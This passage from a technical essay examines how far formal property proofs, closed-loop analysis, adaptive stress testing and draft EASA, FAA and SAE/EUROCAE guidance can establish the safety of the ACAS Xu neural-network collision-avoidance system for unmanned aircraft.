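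Both the safety net and the diagrams make the system agree with the table, so they also reproduce any violations of the rule in the table. In their present form, the diagrams can replace the tables only for encounters with a single intruder. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for the different intruders before choosing an advisory, and the diagrams don't contain those scores. Adding them would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

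## How much does a passed check add to the case that a system is safe?

A network that satisfies the rule for distant, slow intruders has met one small requirement. To use that result in a safety argument, an engineer has to trace it to something that could go wrong in flight.

| Step | Example for ACAS Xu | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | the system orders a turn that nobody needs | other hazards may matter more |
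| Requirement | no turn for an intruder that poses no threat | "no threat" needs a definition |
| Rule | Property 12, which requires "clear of conflict" (COC) throughout the distant, slow region | the region includes some collision courses |
| Evidence | a proof for the network N₃,₃ | the proof covers one network out of 45 |

The proof supports only the last step. If the region is badly chosen, even a perfect proof establishes the wrong thing.

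A needless turn takes the ownship off its route and can bring it into conflict with a third aircraft. Frequent needless alerts also teach pilots to distrust the system. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe how engineers measure needless alerts by counting those given in encounters that aren't safety-critical. Engineers usually measure safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and follow its advice.

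Property 12 can reduce needless alerts but not missed ones. The size of the reduction depends on how often encounters fall in the region the property covers. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 does, and an unchecked network orders a needless turn in 2 per cent of those. Fixing the network would prevent one needless turn per five million encounters. The true benefit may be even smaller, because few unmanned aircraft fly faster than sound.

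### A model that never orders a turn

A model that always advises COC passes Property 12 and every other rule that requires COC. Its risk ratio is 1, because both aircraft fly as they would without it.

Properties 3 and 4 catch this model, but they cover very little of a network's input range. Property 3's region is about one part in 40 million of that range. Property 4 fixes the relative heading at exactly 0, so its region has no volume.

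A model could therefore order a turn only where one of the ten original rules requires it and give COC everywhere else. It would pass all ten but prevent hardly any collisions. In Property 3's region, for example, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. A rule that usefully complements the one for distant, slow aircraft would have to apply much earlier and cover every direction from which a collision is possible.

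### Correct decisions that add up to a collision

Even good rules for near intruders judge one decision at a time, which engineers call open-loop checking. A flight is a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the inputs to the next. Suppose a rule requires a turn but accepts any direction, as Properties 3 and 4 do. An ownship flying at 1,000 ft/s could get these advisories in four seconds:

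| Second | Advisory | Heading afterwards | Sideways position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strong left | 3° left | 26 ft left |
| 2 | strong right | straight ahead | 52 ft left |
| 3 | strong right | 3° right | 26 ft left |
| 4 | strong left | straight ahead | 0 ft |

Every advisory obeys the rule, but the ownship returns to its original line. Four seconds of "strong left" advisories would have moved it about 420 ft off that line.

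Closed-loop checking covers the whole flight. Bak and Tran did this for the ACAS Xu networks under assumptions that favour the system. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. The ownship's speed is also constant, and it flies straight when the advisory is COC. Each flight starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart. A flight fails if they come within 500 ft horizontally when no vertical separation remains.

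Bak and Tran started from the failures and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions and speeds, the ownship's heading, the last advisory and whether the vertical gap had been closing.
2. For each group, they ran the motion backwards by one second to find where the aircraft must have been.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on each grid point and kept the points where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
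4. They repeated this until no points remained, which clears the group, or until the aircraft were out of range, which gives a complete flight from a safe start to a near collision.
5. They replayed any such flight on the original networks, without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened without rounding. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to avoid it. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

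In another, more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. A risk ratio can hide such a fault. If 1,000 simulated encounters would end in a near collision without the system and 100 do with it, the ratio is 0.1, whether the system failed to prevent all 100 or failed to prevent 60 and caused the other 40.

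Most of the collisions that Bak and Tran describe involve a slow ownship and a fast intruder. They therefore limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and proved that the system is then safe if it rounds its inputs to the grid. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It doesn't extend to the original networks, which don't round their inputs. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and there was a collision at 964 ft/s with the original networks.

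Property 12 applies only when the ownship flies at 1,145 ft/s or more, inside the band where the rounded system is safe. A network could obey it and still have the collisions at lower speeds. The favourable assumptions also make the collisions stronger evidence than the proof, because a collision despite perfect sensors shows a fault in the system itself, whereas the proof does not rule out collisions when an intruder turns.

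*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a mathematical proof about the aircraft's motion that establishes the safe advisories in each situation. A verifier then only has to show that the network always picks one of them, without simulating the flight and the network together. The guarantee has no time limit, whereas closed-loop methods often cover only a fixed period. The paper applies the method to networks that give vertical advisories, which earlier studies had proved safe in some special cases and unsafe in others.

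### Searching simulated flights for likely failures

Aviation engineers usually test these systems on encounters that resemble real traffic. For ACAS X, they used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. The model draws a starting situation, then moves both aircraft forward step by step. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes several sets of encounters used in this work, including one in which the ownship hovers while the intruder loiters, passes, lands or takes off.

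Plain random simulation can easily miss rare failures. Katz, Moss and colleagues point out that measuring a probability of one in a billion takes billions of encounters. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations of encounters in which the vertical gap was closing. Batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged 0.07 near collisions each, so more than nine in ten batches would contain none.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous encounters more often and giving each one less weight. If a type of encounter makes up one in 1,000 real encounters but half of the simulated ones, each failure of that type counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate stays correct on average, but the tester has to know roughly which encounters are dangerous.

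Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search a simulator for likely failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the method for ACAS X. The simulator models the sensors, aircraft and pilots, and random numbers determine how each behaves. The program chooses the seeds that produce those numbers and tries to cause a near mid-air collision. Its reward is based on the logarithm of each step's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision.

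*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X and compared them with TCAS. It reports that ACAS X had significantly better overall safety and alert rates. Failures found this way are likely as well as dangerous, so engineers know to fix them first. But because the method favors likely failures, it is unlikely to test a supersonic drone approaching a nearly stationary aircraft. Extreme-value checks complement it by covering such inputs.

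Simulators also need checking against real flights. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools. The flights also revealed several performance problems. A nine-month trial across the United States then showed that the system's warnings about nearby traffic and its tracking software needed changes.

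### Extreme readings that are wrong

In the cases so far, the intruder really is distant and slow. But a faulty sensor can report the same values for an aircraft that is about to hit the ownship, and a network that obeys Property 12 will then advise COC every time. The proof is still valid, because it covers only how the network responds to sensor readings, not whether those readings are accurate.

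The system therefore has to check the reading before passing it to the network. If neither aircraft exceeds 1,200 ft/s, the distance between them can change by at most 2,400 ft in a second. A reading that jumps from 8,000 to 57,000 ft in that time must be wrong. The system can discard it and rely on earlier readings for a while, or warn that it can't give advice. A rule that keeps the previous decision would be unsuitable here, because the previous advisory may be out of date within seconds. If the limit on changes in distance were too low, such as 1,000 ft per second, the system would also discard genuine readings of a fast intruder.

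Katz, Moss and colleagues describe other safeguards. Aircraft broadcast their own positions, but a collision avoidance system must confirm a broadcast by contacting the other aircraft's transponder before relying on it. If TCAS is very unsure where an intruder is, it holds back its advice. ACAS X averages the costs over several possible situations, weighted by probability, and an invented example shows why this helps:

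| Possible situation | Weight | Cost of COC | Cost of strong left |
|---|---|---|---|
| intruder distant | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| intruder near | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| weighted average | | 20.8 | 8 |

The intruder is probably distant, but the system orders a turn because a mistake would be so dangerous. Property 12 doesn't forbid this, since one of the two situations lies outside its region. If every situation lay inside the region and the network obeyed the rule for each, COC would also have the lowest average. ACAS X then adds further costs, for example to keep its turn compatible with the other aircraft's, and these could still change the advisory. Because of the averaging and the added costs, proving that the network obeys the property doesn't quite prove that the system does.

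### What aviation authorities ask for

In autumn 2026, Europe's rules for learned components in aviation and the main industry standard were both still drafts.

In a 2026 discussion paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it is supposed to handle. The evidence includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment. An extreme-value check fits this description if its rule comes from a hazard in that assessment.

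EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives more detailed guidance. Under it, developers should define the range of inputs and show that their data and tests leave no gaps in it. One suggested method is to divide the range into boxes and examine each. Dividing each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes, and the distant, slow region lies within 100 of them. Developers who looked only at average accuracy could easily overlook those boxes.

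Whether a rule matters can also depend on the choice of domain. A company whose drones never exceed 400 ft/s could declare that limit, which would exclude the whole distant, slow region but not the collisions that Bak and Tran found with slow ownships. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, argues that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining these domains, and it proposes a method.

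EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. Its proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and aims to keep aviation as safe as it is now. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published the proposal in November 2025 and stopped taking public comments in March 2026, but had not published its responses by September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. A new edition of the concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. An unmanned aircraft that carries out its own avoidance turns might fall into that category.

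The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the industry standard together, so it has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. Their slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The ACAS Xu networks meet both conditions. The slides treat safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and acceptable error.

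The draft standard also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation engineers grade components from A to E, where A means that failure could be catastrophic, and the first edition covers nothing above C. If the hazard assessment puts a collision avoidance network at A or B, its makers can't use the standard, however many rules they have proved. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

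The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that systems that learn their behaviour, instead of having it designed, pose a new safety challenge. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that one of the roadmap's seven principles is to use existing aviation processes. Yet the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning warns that traditional design assurance isn't enough. The two positions are compatible if the approval process stays the same but the evidence used in it changes.

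The FAA has also funded research into what that evidence could be. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews testing and verification methods for uses such as collision avoidance, and notes that people are still unsure how to certify them with confidence. A report by Paul, Prince and colleagues bases its safety argument on Overarching Properties, three general conditions for approving a system. The developers must have described the right behaviour, the system must behave as described, and anything else it does must be harmless. A proof of Property 12 helps with the second condition, but it can't show that COC is the right advice or that the network is harmless outside the region.

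### Do a few rules cover enough?

SAE International and EUROCAE point out that engineers can trace ordinary source code back to the requirements it fulfils, but cannot do this for the weights of a neural network. The best argument for using formal rules in certification is that a proved rule partly restores this link, because it ties a requirement to the finished network's behaviour on every input in a region.

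Proofs for networks this small are also quick to repeat. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months, and that rerunning the simulations after every change took substantial resources. Under Kaulen and colleagues' time limit, the best verifiers need at most six hours to recheck all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems.

Those 186 problems cover very little. Of these, 180 check Properties 1 to 4, which together cover about 0.02 per cent of each network's input range. The other six each concern a single network. One of them, Property 7, covers its network's whole input range but forbids only strong turns.

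Volume is a poor measure of a rule's importance, since a small region may contain the most dangerous encounters, but this adds little to the case for these four rules. The distant, slow region is rare in flight as well as small, and Property 3 applies when it is almost too late to turn.

Engineers could also write many more rules, or store the lookup table's advisory wherever the network disagrees with the table. This would cover far more situations, but the network would then be only as safe as the table.

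The more promising reply is to derive the rules from the aircraft's motion, as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* does. Such rules can cover every situation from which a safe escape exists. If the assumptions about motion hold, a network that obeys all of the rules can't steer the aircraft into a collision. Most of the difficulty is then in getting those assumptions right, such as how sharply an intruder may turn and how quickly the ownship responds.
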